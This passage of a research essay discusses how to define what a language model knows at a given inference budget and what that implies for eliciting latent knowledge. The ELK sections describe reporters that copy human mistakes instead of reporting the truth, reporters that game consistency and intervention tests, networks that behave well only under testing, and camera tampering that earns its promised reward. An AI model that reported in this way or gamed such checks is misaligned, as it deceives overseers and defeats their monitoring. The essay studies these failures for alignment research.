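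Kale then trained a simple predictor on five open models. It used a model's hidden states from before the model solved a question to estimate what a probe would read afterwards. On factual questions, a probe trained on the early states ranked right answers above wrong ones 70% of the time, compared with 73% for the new predictor and 76% for a probe on the later states. On mathematics the figures were 63%, 65% and 67%. Part of the later confidence could therefore be predicted from the early states, but the predictor had learned from hundreds of finished answers, and the model itself may have had no way to make the same prediction.

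### Whether a model's own writing is evidence

The martingale property is easiest to justify when new information comes from outside. In their experiments on invented proteins, Filbry and colleagues specified how likely each result was for each protein type, so Bayes' theorem determined the correct change in belief. A chain of thought contains nothing from outside except the random sampling of its tokens.

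The text a model writes as it reasons can be evidence about arithmetic for the model, though it never would be for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. When the model writes that 4,837 × 200 is 967,400, it has done a calculation that it hadn't done before, and it should change its credences accordingly. Recalling a relevant fact from its weights can also give it reason to change them.

A model should give no weight to some of the text it writes. If it writes "the digit is probably 9" only because that token was sampled, reading the sentence back should not make it more confident that the digit is 9. Kim and colleagues' repeated answers come close to this case, since each is a random draw from probabilities the model already had.

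The martingale test can't distinguish these cases. Suppose the first word of a model's reasoning is "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the rest of the reasoning supports that word, so the model's credence ends at 0.9 after "yes" or 0.3 after "no". The average credence stays at 0.6 and the model passes, although the reasoning provided no information about whether the claim is true. To detect the problem, we would have to check whether claims that end at 0.9 are true more often than claims that end at 0.3.

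### What a failed test shows

If credences at a small budget predictably rise or fall at a larger one, the credences at one or both budgets are flawed, but the test doesn't show which. On the fruit questions that Gema and colleagues used, short answers were often right and long reasoning made them worse. A model that matched its early credence to its expected later one would only have made the mistake sooner. Such matching is useful when the later credence is better, which self-trust assumes. An inductor's traders justify that assumption, but a network has no traders during inference.

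An improvement in credence counts against the earlier credence only if the model could have predicted the change with the computation it had then. Anyone with a calculator could predict the rise from 0.1 to 0.98 for the thousands digit, but this is no criticism of the model's state at 0 tokens. He and colleagues' test is fairer in this respect because it uses only the prior belief to predict each change. This takes almost no computation, so a model could in principle make the same adjustment at the small budget.

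Entrenchment also weakens the definition of budget-relative knowledge, which depends on further reasoning being a real test of a high credence. A model that mostly adds arguments for its first opinion will easily pass that test, whether or not it has examined the claim. If the opinion happens to be true, it may count as knowledge under the definition for the wrong reason.

Passing the martingale test shouldn't be a condition for knowledge, since a model can know the last digit of a product even if its opinions about elections drift badly. The test is more useful for deciding when a short run can stand in for a long one. If the martingale property holds across a class of questions, the 4% limit on collapsing credences applies to that class. If it fails, finding out what the model would believe after 5,000 tokens requires running it for all 5,000.

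## What budget-relative knowledge means for eliciting latent knowledge

The reporter in the SmartVault is supposed to tell the owner what the predictor knows. If knowledge depends on an inference budget, we have to decide how much computation the reporter may use before it answers, and how much of what it finds should count as the predictor's knowledge.

### Translating or simulating

Christiano and colleagues contrast two reporters. The first, a direct translator, converts the conclusions the predictor has already reached into human terms. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space but none for where the diamond is. The translator checks the points, finds the diamond in the robber's bag, and answers that it has left the pedestal, even if the predicted video still shows it there.

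A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from only the earlier footage, the planned actions and the forecast footage. If the footage looks normal, it answers that the diamond is safe, whatever the predictor has inferred about the bag.

The translator and the human simulator do equally well in training unless people mislabel some scenes. The simulator then does better because it copies the mistakes. Harder training questions may not help. Suppose a person could find 100 software flaws, and the vault's human operator exploits flaw 9 to fool the camera. The operator can label the scene correctly even if an observer would have checked only flaws 12, 17 and 90. Training on that label catches a reporter that imitates a casual observer, but one that imitates a person who checks all 100 flaws still passes and would miss an attack based on physics that no person understands. More thinking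 can therefore produce a better human simulator without producing a translator.

### Three budgets for a reporter

Suppose the owner asks whether the real diamond is on the pedestal. In one scene, the predictor has inferred that a robber will steal the diamond from behind a screen that shows a picture of it. In another, the predictor has inferred only that the robber's bag gains the diamond's weight. In a third, someone swapped the diamond for a fake last week and described the swap in a weakly encrypted message, which the predictor has stored without doing any computation to decrypt it.

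| What the predictor has worked out | Reporter only translates | Reporter computes a little more | Reporter reasons at length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robber takes the diamond | Reports the theft | Reports the theft | Reports the theft |
| The bag gains the diamond's weight | "Unknown" | Reports the theft | Reports the theft |
| Nothing about the swap | "Unknown" | "Unknown" | Reports the swap |

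A reporter that only translates never attributes knowledge to the predictor that it lacks, but it misses a theft that the predictor could infer in one easy step. What counts as only translating is also less clear than it looks, because translation takes computation too. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. If the predictor tracks cells while people think in terms of moving objects, the translator has to check every cell in an object's pattern. For large enough objects, this can take more computation than simulating a person who reasons about whole objects.

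Long reasoning gives the owner the most information, but it would be a mistake to treat the answer in the table's last entry as the predictor's knowledge. A reporter with unlimited time could even ignore the predictor's conclusions and derive everything again from the predictor's inputs.

Long reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to the truth either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") reviews 197 proposals from a contest in early 2022. Some entrants suggested training a reporter to imitate increasingly careful human judges, H(1), H(2), ..., H(N), in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objects that the reporter might instead learn to imitate some later judge, H(M), who still overlooks certain kinds of tampering.

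The middle option seems best, but "a little more" needs a baseline. In their formal statement of the problem, Christiano and colleagues require the predictor and reporter together to take about as long to run as the original predictor. If a forecast takes 10^15 operations, an extra 1% is 10^13, which may be plenty to simulate a person, so a small relative budget doesn't exclude the human simulator.

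We could separate the reporter's work from the predictor's by training a second reporter that has the same budget and sees the predictor's inputs but not its internal state. This is the same kind of control used for trained translators of hidden states. In the scene with the bag, the second reporter would have to repeat much of the forecast before it could infer the theft, so we should credit the predictor with most of the work. With the encrypted message, both reporters would need the same long search, so we should credit the predictor with none of it. If both reporters find an easy fact, the control can't show whether the predictor already knew it or the first reporter worked it out, but the owner gets the answer either way.

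The owner can still use long reasoning as a separate investigation. In practice, Christiano and colleagues recommend training a variety of reporters and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. The same policy would make sense for one reporter run at several budgets, though it would produce more false alarms.

### Charging the reporter for computation

A limit on computation might also make training favor the translator. The simulator must reason from the footage, whereas the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing the reporter for the time it takes. They find that this can fail when the predictor is very large. If it has 10^13 variables, even looking up the relevant ones may take a lot of computation, while the computation needed to simulate a person may stay the same.

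A refined penalty counts both the reporter's own computation and all the predictor's computation that produced the variables the reporter reads. The translator can then stop as soon as the predictor's computation has determined that the robber takes the diamond. The simulator normally needs the finished footage, because a clue might appear at the end, such as a tear in the robber's screen.

But suppose a very competent robber disables the camera first, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the predictor has worked out the tampering, a reporter can infer that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. The reporter can save computation by answering "safe" at this point. The penalty rewards this shortcut if it ever saves time in training without causing an error there. Predicting what a person will believe can take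 less computation than working out what is true, so a tight budget may favor the wrong reporter.

### What "knows" means in the original problem

Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of knowledge and leave the final decision to human judgment. In an appendix, they list features that would together be strong evidence that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave. The question must have a clear meaning, for instance, and the model must understand how people use the words. The most important features concern what the model does with the information:

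- Some feature of its computation reliably tracks the fact in question, and this is why the model predicts well.
- On this particular input, its prediction does much better than it would have done if the answer it gave had been true.

The tampered camera meets both conditions, because the predictor's forecast of an undisturbed picture is right only if the robber has tampered with the camera. The missing diamond may not meet them, because once a screen hides the pedestal, the picture is the same whether or not the diamond is behind it. The owner should therefore ask whether the camera shows what is happening, as well as where the diamond is. The predictor needs the answer to the first question to make its forecast, so the reporter can probably find it on a smaller budget.

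These conditions imply a budget because they concern the computation the model actually performs on a given input. They also differ from the definition based on credence curves, which can count something as knowledge only if some read-out reveals it. Under these conditions, a model's use of a fact can be evidence that it knows the fact, even if it never reports it. But in the appendix, Christiano and colleagues offer the conditions as evidence of knowledge, not as a definition. They accept that meeting all the conditions might be neither necessary nor sufficient for really knowing something.

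### An overseer that knows more

The nearest earlier proposal to a budget-relative account is Paul Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). Christiano wrote that he had "no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief", so he compared whole sets of beliefs instead. He considered every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to any computation C, which could be the predictor. For example, we could take C's answers at face value, or we could watch it play chess, assume it is trying to win, and infer its beliefs about the position.

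We could also ask how C's output depends on the facts. If C outputs 1 when given 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had been composite, then C "knows" that the number is prime. This method suits the SmartVault predictor because it doesn't require C to answer questions in words. But 113,327 could not have been composite, so the method has to define what C would have output in an impossible situation. Christiano was unsure whether anyone could make this precise.

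He then asks for an overseer, A, whose stated beliefs are better informed than any beliefs we could reasonably ascribe to C. Being more accurate on every question would be too much to ask, since even learning a true fact will move some beliefs in the wrong direction. Instead, he uses the point of view of a judge, such as the owner. Let E stand for the judge's expectations, E_A for the overseer's and E_C for those ascribed to C. The overseer epistemically dominates C if

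E[X | Φ(E_A, E_C)] = E[E_A[X] | Φ(E_A, E_C)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple piece of information Φ about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose the judge learns that the overseer gives a credence of 0.9 to tampering and that C's ascribed credence is 0.2. The judge's own credence should then be about 0.9. If the judge would settle on 0.7 because C's opinion seemed to deserve some weight, the overseer doesn't dominate C.

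The condition resembles self-trust, in which a logical inductor defers to its own later credences. It also needs a similar precaution against self-reference, so Φ can't depend on the values of the beliefs to arbitrary precision.

No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, so the overseer has to grow with C. Christiano calls a family of overseers ascription universal if, for every C, the overseer matched to C dominates it. He is mainly interested in overseers only slightly more powerful than C. In a comment below the essay, he hopes, for example, that an idealised hierarchy of people who delegate questions to one another would, with budget kn, dominate such a hierarchy with budget n, for some constant k above 1.

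This requirement is close to giving the reporter a little more computation, but it avoids having to decide whether C already knew something. If C designs a computer with a back door that would work, the overseer has to know about the back door, whether or not C noticed it. This is probably the better requirement for the owner's safety, but it is an incomplete account of what C knows, because an overseer could dominate the predictor without revealing which facts the predictor had worked out.

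Dominance also depends on what the judge knows. If the overseer lacks any relevant fact that the judge knows, the judge will sometimes have reason to disagree with the overseer. Christiano considers this a flaw in the definition and suspects that fixing it would require an account of justified belief. He also thought that none of the practical designs he listed would be universal without further ideas.

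### Beliefs that the interpreter supplies

Without limits on how we ascribe knowledge, we could credit a network with knowing almost anything. An ascription could supply the knowledge it is meant to find, just as a trained translator of hidden states could do the multiplication itself. Christiano requires that the ascription not do the "hard work", but he explains this only through examples.

We could limit the ascription procedure's computing time, much as we would limit a reporter's, and test it on many products so that it can't pass by memorising one answer.

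A commenter on the essay raised the more basic objection that interpreters' assumptions about an imperfectly rational agent determine which beliefs they ascribe to it, so they prescribe beliefs instead of discovering them. Christiano replied that he doesn't assume there is any fact about what a system believes, and doesn't mind if some ascriptions are silly. Someone could say that an addition program has beliefs about which operations please God, but the judge has no reason to trust those beliefs, so they are easy to dominate. A program's beliefs are hard to dominate only if the program does real work.

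This is a good defence of dominance, which covers all reasonable ascriptions at once. It doesn't help someone who wants to know what a network knows at 500 tokens, because they have to choose one ascription, and different choices can give different answers.

The LessWrong essay *ELK Thought Dump* raises a related objection, that assigning meaning is central to the problem. The essay compares beliefs to a map, which needs a key before it can be right or wrong about the territory. A reporter that can choose the key can make its answers true. If it interprets "the diamond is on the pedestal" as "the camera shows a diamond on the pedestal", its answer is true in that sense even while the diamond is being stolen. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that, when the correct translation is very complicated, a reporter could more or less invent the structure researchers hope to find.

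One reply is to check whether the answers are consistent with each other. In one example, a plan repeatedly accesses one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt the camera. It gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defence of the diamond 1%, so there is about a 50% chance that the picture will look fine. A person who doesn't understand the trick would give each event 1%. A human simulator takes the 50% from the predictor and explains it with the person's model, which makes tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so it reports about a 25% chance of each and almost no chance of both. People had no reason to expect such a strong negative correlation between the two events, so it could expose the simulator.

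A reporter could learn to detect such correlations and adjust its answers to hide them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this would often take less computation than translating, though they consider the argument far from conclusive. Like models trained against a trader, a reporter may learn to give consistent answers without becoming truthful.

Christiano also replies with an argument from simplicity. The right interpretation should give a single explanation for why the computation respects facts we already know and why its predictions succeed. An invented interpretation would need a separate explanation for each, so a careful reasoner should find it less likely. He calls this argument speculative, and it gives no guarantee when the true translation is more complicated than a good simulation of a person.

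### Information that is used but not reported

A logical inductor's beliefs are its prices by definition, but a network's read-out may omit or get wrong a fact that the network uses to compute its forecast. This possible mismatch is the main obstacle to using credence curves to elicit latent knowledge.

A human simulator could pass most of the tests that researchers apply to credences. It answers from a single model of the world, so its credences at one budget could be coherent. They needn't drift as its budget grows, and they would be well calibrated on scenes that people understand. But during an undetectable theft, it would still give "the camera is working" a credence near 1 at every budget. Under the definition of budget-relative knowledge, that claim wouldn't count as known, because it is false. But the predictor wouldn't count as knowing about the tampering either, and that is the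 fact the owner most needs.

Better probes may not close the gap. The Alignment Research Center considers a predictor that stores its conclusions as a list of sentences in an internal language. Where it stores a given fact could depend on which facts it inferred first, so no fixed set of neurons would always hold the answer.

Researchers could instead test whether the network uses what the reporter describes. One contest entry proposed making the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes the reporter's answer, rerunning the rest of the computation, and checking whether the new answers are consistent. If the reporter had found the variable for tampering, removing the tampering should also change the forecast footage. The Alignment Research Center found that a reporter could pass this test without describing what the network uses. It could monitor one small, otherwise unimportant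 part of the predictor's state and treat any change there as a signal to give answers that fit a plausible alternative story. The smallest change would then alter the reporter's answers but nothing the predictor represents about the vault.

The test would be harder to cheat if it also required a specific change in the footage. Even then, it would show only that the network uses some piece of information, and someone would still have to work out what that information means.

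### A trader who is right

A logical inductor also contains information that its prices barely reflect. Suppose trader 1 always values the claim "the thousands digit is 9" at 0.1, while trader 5 has done the multiplication and values it at 0.98. If only these two bet on the claim and neither is short of money, the price is again their weighted average. With weights of 1/2 and 1/32, the price is about 15 cents, so the inductor's credence in the 9 is about 0.15 even though trader 5 has the right answer. This may be a reasonable picture of latent knowledge in a network that has computed the right digit in one internal pathway but gives more weight to a crude guess from another.

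It is misleading to credit the market with a trader's knowledge if we chose that trader after learning the answer. If ten minor traders are each certain of a different digit, one is always right, but the market no more knows the digit than someone who writes down all ten. We would be using our own knowledge of the answer to pick out the right trader. A trader's correct belief is better evidence of knowledge if the same trader has been right about many earlier products. A pathway in a network has no such betting record, so researchers would have to test it on other products.

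The picture also fits the SmartVault badly, because the predictor's information about tampering determines the forecast and so is not a minority view. A closer comparison is a rich trader that privately infers that the robber has tampered with the camera, uses this to set the prices of claims about the footage, and never bets on the diamond. The footage prices would be very accurate, but the price of "the diamond is safe" could be almost anything. If no proved sentence ever had any bearing on the diamond, no trader could profit by correcting that price. Training a predictor only on footage creates the same situation, because it rewards the network for using its information about the robber but never for reporting it.

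## Accounts that index knowledge by something other than time

A time index alone can't describe what the predictor in the SmartVault knows, because a larger inference budget doesn't help if the reporter never reports what the predictor has worked out. Other theories make knowledge relative to a purpose, a procedure, a class of predictors, a set of arguments or a record of rewards.

### Available for one purpose but not another

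Many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", but immediately recognize "dreamt" as a word. In *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021), the philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo argue that a description of a person's state of mind must include both the information the person has and the purposes it is available for. They propose an access table, which pairs each purpose with the information available for it.

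The SmartVault is a good case for this account. The predictor's table would list the tampering under "forecasting the footage" but not under "telling the owner about the diamond", and we wouldn't have to decide whether the predictor really knows about it. The account also fits an experiment in *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023), in which models trained to give fictional celebrities' descriptions from their names couldn't give the names from the descriptions.

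A model might be unable to supply the thousands digit of 4,837 × 6,291 but still be able to reject 30,424,567 as the answer. The product must be divisible by 9 because 6,291 is, and 30,424,567 is not, since its digits add up to 31.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a separate purpose. If every prompt has its own row, the table only records the model's answers. In *Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience* (2022), Elga and Rayo limit this freedom by requiring some coherence within each row. As a person's attention shifts, further "obvious" logical facts become available, and the person can weigh up what to think about next, which the logical induction algorithm never does. But the theory needs a standard of obviousness, and it isn't clear what should be obvious to a network.

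### The procedure that gives the answer

In the standard logic of knowledge, an agent knows whatever is true in every situation it can't tell apart from the real one, so it is logically omniscient. *Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1994) notes that in this model the system's designer ascribes the knowledge and the agent doesn't have to compute it. The paper instead gives each agent an algorithm that takes a claim φ and the agent's current state and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent explicitly knows φ if and only if the algorithm returns "Yes". *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* explains that "?" can mean the algorithm lacked the resources to find the answer.

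This removes logical omniscience, since an agent can know the rules of multiplication and still get "?" for the thousands digit of 4,837 × 6,291. The account also distinguishes between procedures that take about the same time. When asked whether the product exceeds 30 million, a procedure that compares it with 4,800 × 6,250 returns "Yes", while one that compares it with 5,000 × 6,000 returns "?".

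The time-indexed definition of knowledge is close to a special case of algorithmic knowledge. The algorithm runs the network up to budget b, applies the read-out, and returns "Yes" if the credence is at least 1 − e. The definition also requires the credence to stay high at larger budgets. According to *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, the original theory allows the algorithm to change at every state of the system, so it could already differ from one budget to the next. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* suggests modelling feasible knowledge with algorithms that run in polynomial time, the same limit that Garrabrant and colleagues placed on traders.

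The account's weakness is that it accepts any algorithm, including one that always outputs "Yes". Halpern's framework can exclude such algorithms by requiring soundness. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* calls an algorithm sound if it outputs "Yes" only for claims that the agent knows in the standard sense, and "No" only for claims that the agent doesn't. This requirement is too strict for networks, since a single wrong "Yes" in a million products would make the algorithm unsound. It is also too lenient, because it would accept a program that ignored the network and did the long multiplication itself, from which we would learn nothing about the network.

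### Information that a class of predictors can use

In Claude Shannon's theory of information, the two factors carry complete information about their product because they determine it. If the product's thousands digit is equally likely to be any of the ten digits, the factors carry log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information about it. They carry this information whether or not anyone can multiply them, so the theory also assumes logical omniscience.

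Yilun Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, count only the information that some class V of predictors can use. Let f[x](y) be the probability that predictor f gives to the answer y after seeing the input x. The predictive V-information from X to Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average value of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any predictor in V can achieve, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without seeing the input. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives Shannon's answer. If V contains only predictors that can't do better than 0.1 on each thousands digit, the factors carry no usable information about that digit.

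Processing an input can't increase the Shannon information it carries, but it can increase V-information. Decrypting a message makes it readable to a predictor that couldn't break the code. Writing out the four partial products lets a predictor that can add but can't multiply find the product. This is the best argument for the account, because it explains how a chain of thought can inform a model without adding outside evidence.

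V-information is an average over many questions. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced a version for a single question:

log₂ (probability of the right answer with the input) − log₂ (probability of the right answer without it).

In the earlier invented example, the model's credence in the 9 was 0.1 at 0 reasoning tokens and 0.98 at 500. If the credence without the factors is 0.1, the model has 0 bits of usable information at 0 tokens and log₂(0.98/0.1), or about 3.3 bits, at 500. A model also has 0 bits of usable information about whether two distant digits of π are both 7s. Its credence that they are not is 0.99, but a predictor that isn't told which digits are in question would have the same credence.

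V-information measures how much the best predictor in a class V could extract from a hidden state, which may be more than the network has worked out. If V includes predictors that can multiply, a hidden state that stores only two numbers will appear to contain their product. V has to be simple enough to prevent this, but the theory doesn't determine how simple.

An inference budget b can help define the class. V_b could contain every predictor that runs the network for at most b tokens and then applies a simple read-out. Each class includes those with smaller budgets, so usable information cannot fall as b grows, but a credence curve can, as Claude Opus 4's accuracy did when it reasoned for a long time about how many fruits someone had. The best predictor in the class would stop early on those questions. Comparing the usable-information and credence curves would show how much the model loses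 by using its reasoning badly.

### Estimates that depend on the arguments supplied

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from the way mathematicians make guesses about things they can't prove. About one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime. To estimate how many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do, a mathematician can treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent events. Multiplying their probabilities gives about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. The rule behind this step is the presumption of independence:

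E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y], unless there is a known connection between X and Y.

The estimate is open to revision. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but that prediction fails once someone notices that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. For primes that differ by 2, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

A heuristic estimator is a program that would carry out such reasoning in general. It takes a quantity Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns a best guess, G(Y | Π). A proof checker establishes nothing about a claim until it receives a valid proof, but an estimator always gives a number and revises it when given another argument. It doesn't have to find the arguments itself.

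Christiano, Neyman and Xu don't require every argument to improve an estimate, because an argument can move the estimate away from the truth even when nothing is wrong with it. For example, a first argument gives a 2.8% chance that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Checking a small case lowers this to 2.3%, and noticing that every multiple of a solution is also a solution lowers it to 1.4%. Two facts about the distribution of fourth powers then raise it to 1.7% and 2.2%, although the equation has no solution.

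An estimator with no arguments should assign a probability of 0.1 to the thousands digit of 4,837 × 6,291 being 9. Suppose an argument shows that the thousands column of the long multiplication contains 4, 5, 7 and 2, which add up to 18. The digit is 9 only if the carry into that column is 1. The chance of this is about two in three if the estimator treats the digits further right as random and independent, apart from the zeros that end three of the partial products. A further argument shows that the hundreds column adds up to 15 and receives no carry, which raises the estimate to 1.

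Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. They consider the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, the estimate should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, a proof that the second is 4 returns it to 90, and after all twenty proofs it reaches the correct total, 78. But at the start, the estimator should expect its later estimates to be 90. In general, if Π′ is part of Π,

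G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

This is like the rule that a logical inductor's credence tends to match its expected later credence, except that it should hold exactly for every set of arguments. It may be too easy to satisfy, because an estimator could treat any question about its own output as a special case. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore also consider estimators whose errors average zero over a stated range of problems and don't correlate with certain simple predictors. For one problem about products of random variables, they show that computing a linear estimator of this kind is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

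### Deduction and track records

A logical inductor learns to trust methods that have predicted well so far. Christiano, Neyman and Xu object that an inductor wouldn't automatically change its credence on seeing the argument about pairs of primes, although it would learn to trust such arguments after they had predicted well for long enough. They want an estimator that recognises a good argument without needing a track record.

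ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a program that takes n-bit inputs. A simple argument suggests that its average output is 0, but it returns 1 on each of the 100 inputs tried. Someone reasoning inductively would conclude that the average is about 1. A deductive estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because it has no argument connecting those 100 inputs to the rest. If the program always returns 1, ARC expects that a short explanation exists, but the estimator can't use it until someone supplies it.

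This caution is useful for checking a network that might behave well only when someone is testing it. It describes the network's own beliefs less well, since networks learn from track records in training. Christiano, Neyman and Xu say they mainly want to use heuristic arguments to reason about networks, not to capture how networks reason. They also require an estimator to ignore repeated arguments, but Greenblatt found that stating a problem five times helped Claude Opus 4.5 solve it. The repetition added computation but no new argument, so indexing knowledge by arguments alone can't explain the improvement.

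There is also no general heuristic estimator to use. Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed six properties such an estimator should have, including linearity (the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates) and respect for proofs. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six.

ARC has since chosen a narrower goal. A network's average output is usually estimated by running the network on many random inputs. ARC conjectures that an estimator can do at least as well in the same time by analysing the weights, if it also receives a short explanation of the network's structure. The estimator's running time is proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so its answer depends on both an explanation and a budget. In the first version of the conjecture, the explanation could just be the answer. ARC removed this loophole by requiring one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions.

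Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated the average output of simple networks with random weights without running them on any inputs. Their method calculates the average of each neuron's activity, the correlations between neurons and more complicated relationships, one layer at a time. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It was even better at estimating the chance of rare outputs. With eight hidden layers, though, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

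A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so this result doesn't yet help describe what a network knows. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that some relationships the method leaves out can become much more important in a trained network. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) says that he can't analyse how GPT-5.6 works to predict how often it will solve randomly generated maths problems. He can only run it and count how many it solves. He thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

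### Hypotheses that keep their promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, judge a reasoner by its decisions. An agent faces one choice after another and estimates the reward it will get each time, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hypotheses compete to advise it, and each one recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory sets two conditions:

- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
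- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have followed it often enough to show that it doesn't deliver. The total shortfall in those tests must grow without limit.

One algorithm that meets both conditions holds an auction for each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but it cannot bid more than its wealth. The winner pays its bid and receives whatever reward its advice earns. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even a poor one gets further chances.

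Suppose each decision involves a new pair of four-digit numbers, and the agent earns a dollar for naming the thousands digit of their product. One hypothesis multiplies the numbers, promises 98 cents and earns slightly more on average. Another always answers 4, promises a dollar and earns about 10 cents on average. Each test costs the second hypothesis about 90 cents on average, so it can soon afford very few bids. The agent can't keep rejecting the first hypothesis, so the agent must eventually earn at least 98 cents on average.

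The agent needs only a little more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, whereas a logical inductor may have to check exponentially many combinations of sentences. The theory also covers choices whose payoffs depend on the agent itself. Suppose one option pays 50 cents and the other pays a dollar only if the agent's program would choose the first. This agent learns to take the 50 cents, while an agent that already knew everything about its own choice would face a contradiction.

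Like the logical induction criterion, Oesterheld and colleagues' theory guarantees good behavior only in the limit. They argue that no theory could specify how best to use ten hours of computing on any given problem, or what odds to offer on a single unproved conjecture. A finite version is possible if we treat a network's reasoning at some budget as a hypothesis and its stated confidence as the reward it promises. After a thousand questions, the average promised reward minus the average actual reward would be the overconfidence gap, which researchers already measure.

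Rewards are a poor guide to what an agent knows when they depend on appearances. In the SmartVault, a hypothesis that recommends tampering with the camera could always earn the reward it promised, and its record wouldn't show whether the agent knew the diamond was gone.

### Adding a budget to the other indices

The table compares these accounts with credences at an inference budget.

| Knowledge relative to | Does it apply at a finite budget? | Does it allow degrees of belief? | Does it need the network's internals? | Can researchers measure it today? |
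|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference budget | Yes | Yes | Only for budgets counted in layers | Yes |
| Purpose | Yes | Yes | Not for purposes that prompts can test | Partly, one purpose at a time |
| Procedure | Yes | No | No | Yes, apart from soundness |
| Class of predictors | Yes, if the class has a limit | Yes, in probabilities and bits | Only when the input is a hidden state | Yes |
| Arguments | Yes | Yes | Yes, for ARC's estimates of network behavior | For some random networks |
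| Rewards | No | Only as expected rewards | No | Only finite records |

V-information is the most useful addition at present, because researchers can already measure it and it excludes confident guesses that don't depend on the question. Purposes are also easy to add, because the read-out already specifies part of a purpose: the question and its format. An access table could therefore have a row for each purpose and a column for each budget. For the SmartVault, one row would cover forecasts of the footage and another would cover reports to the owner. The forecast row would be harder to fill in, because researchers would have to find out which facts the forecast depends on.

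We could judge a model's credences by the arguments in its working. At budget b, the working contains a set of arguments, Π_b, and we could compare the model's credence in a claim A with G(A | Π_b), the credence that those arguments support. If the model has written only that the thousands column adds up to 18 before the carry, its credence that the thousands digit is 9 should be about two in three. If it has written only "the digit is probably 9", without doing any of the multiplication, its credence should still be 0.1. Nobody has a program that can make this comparison for every question, but a person could do it by hand for long multiplication.
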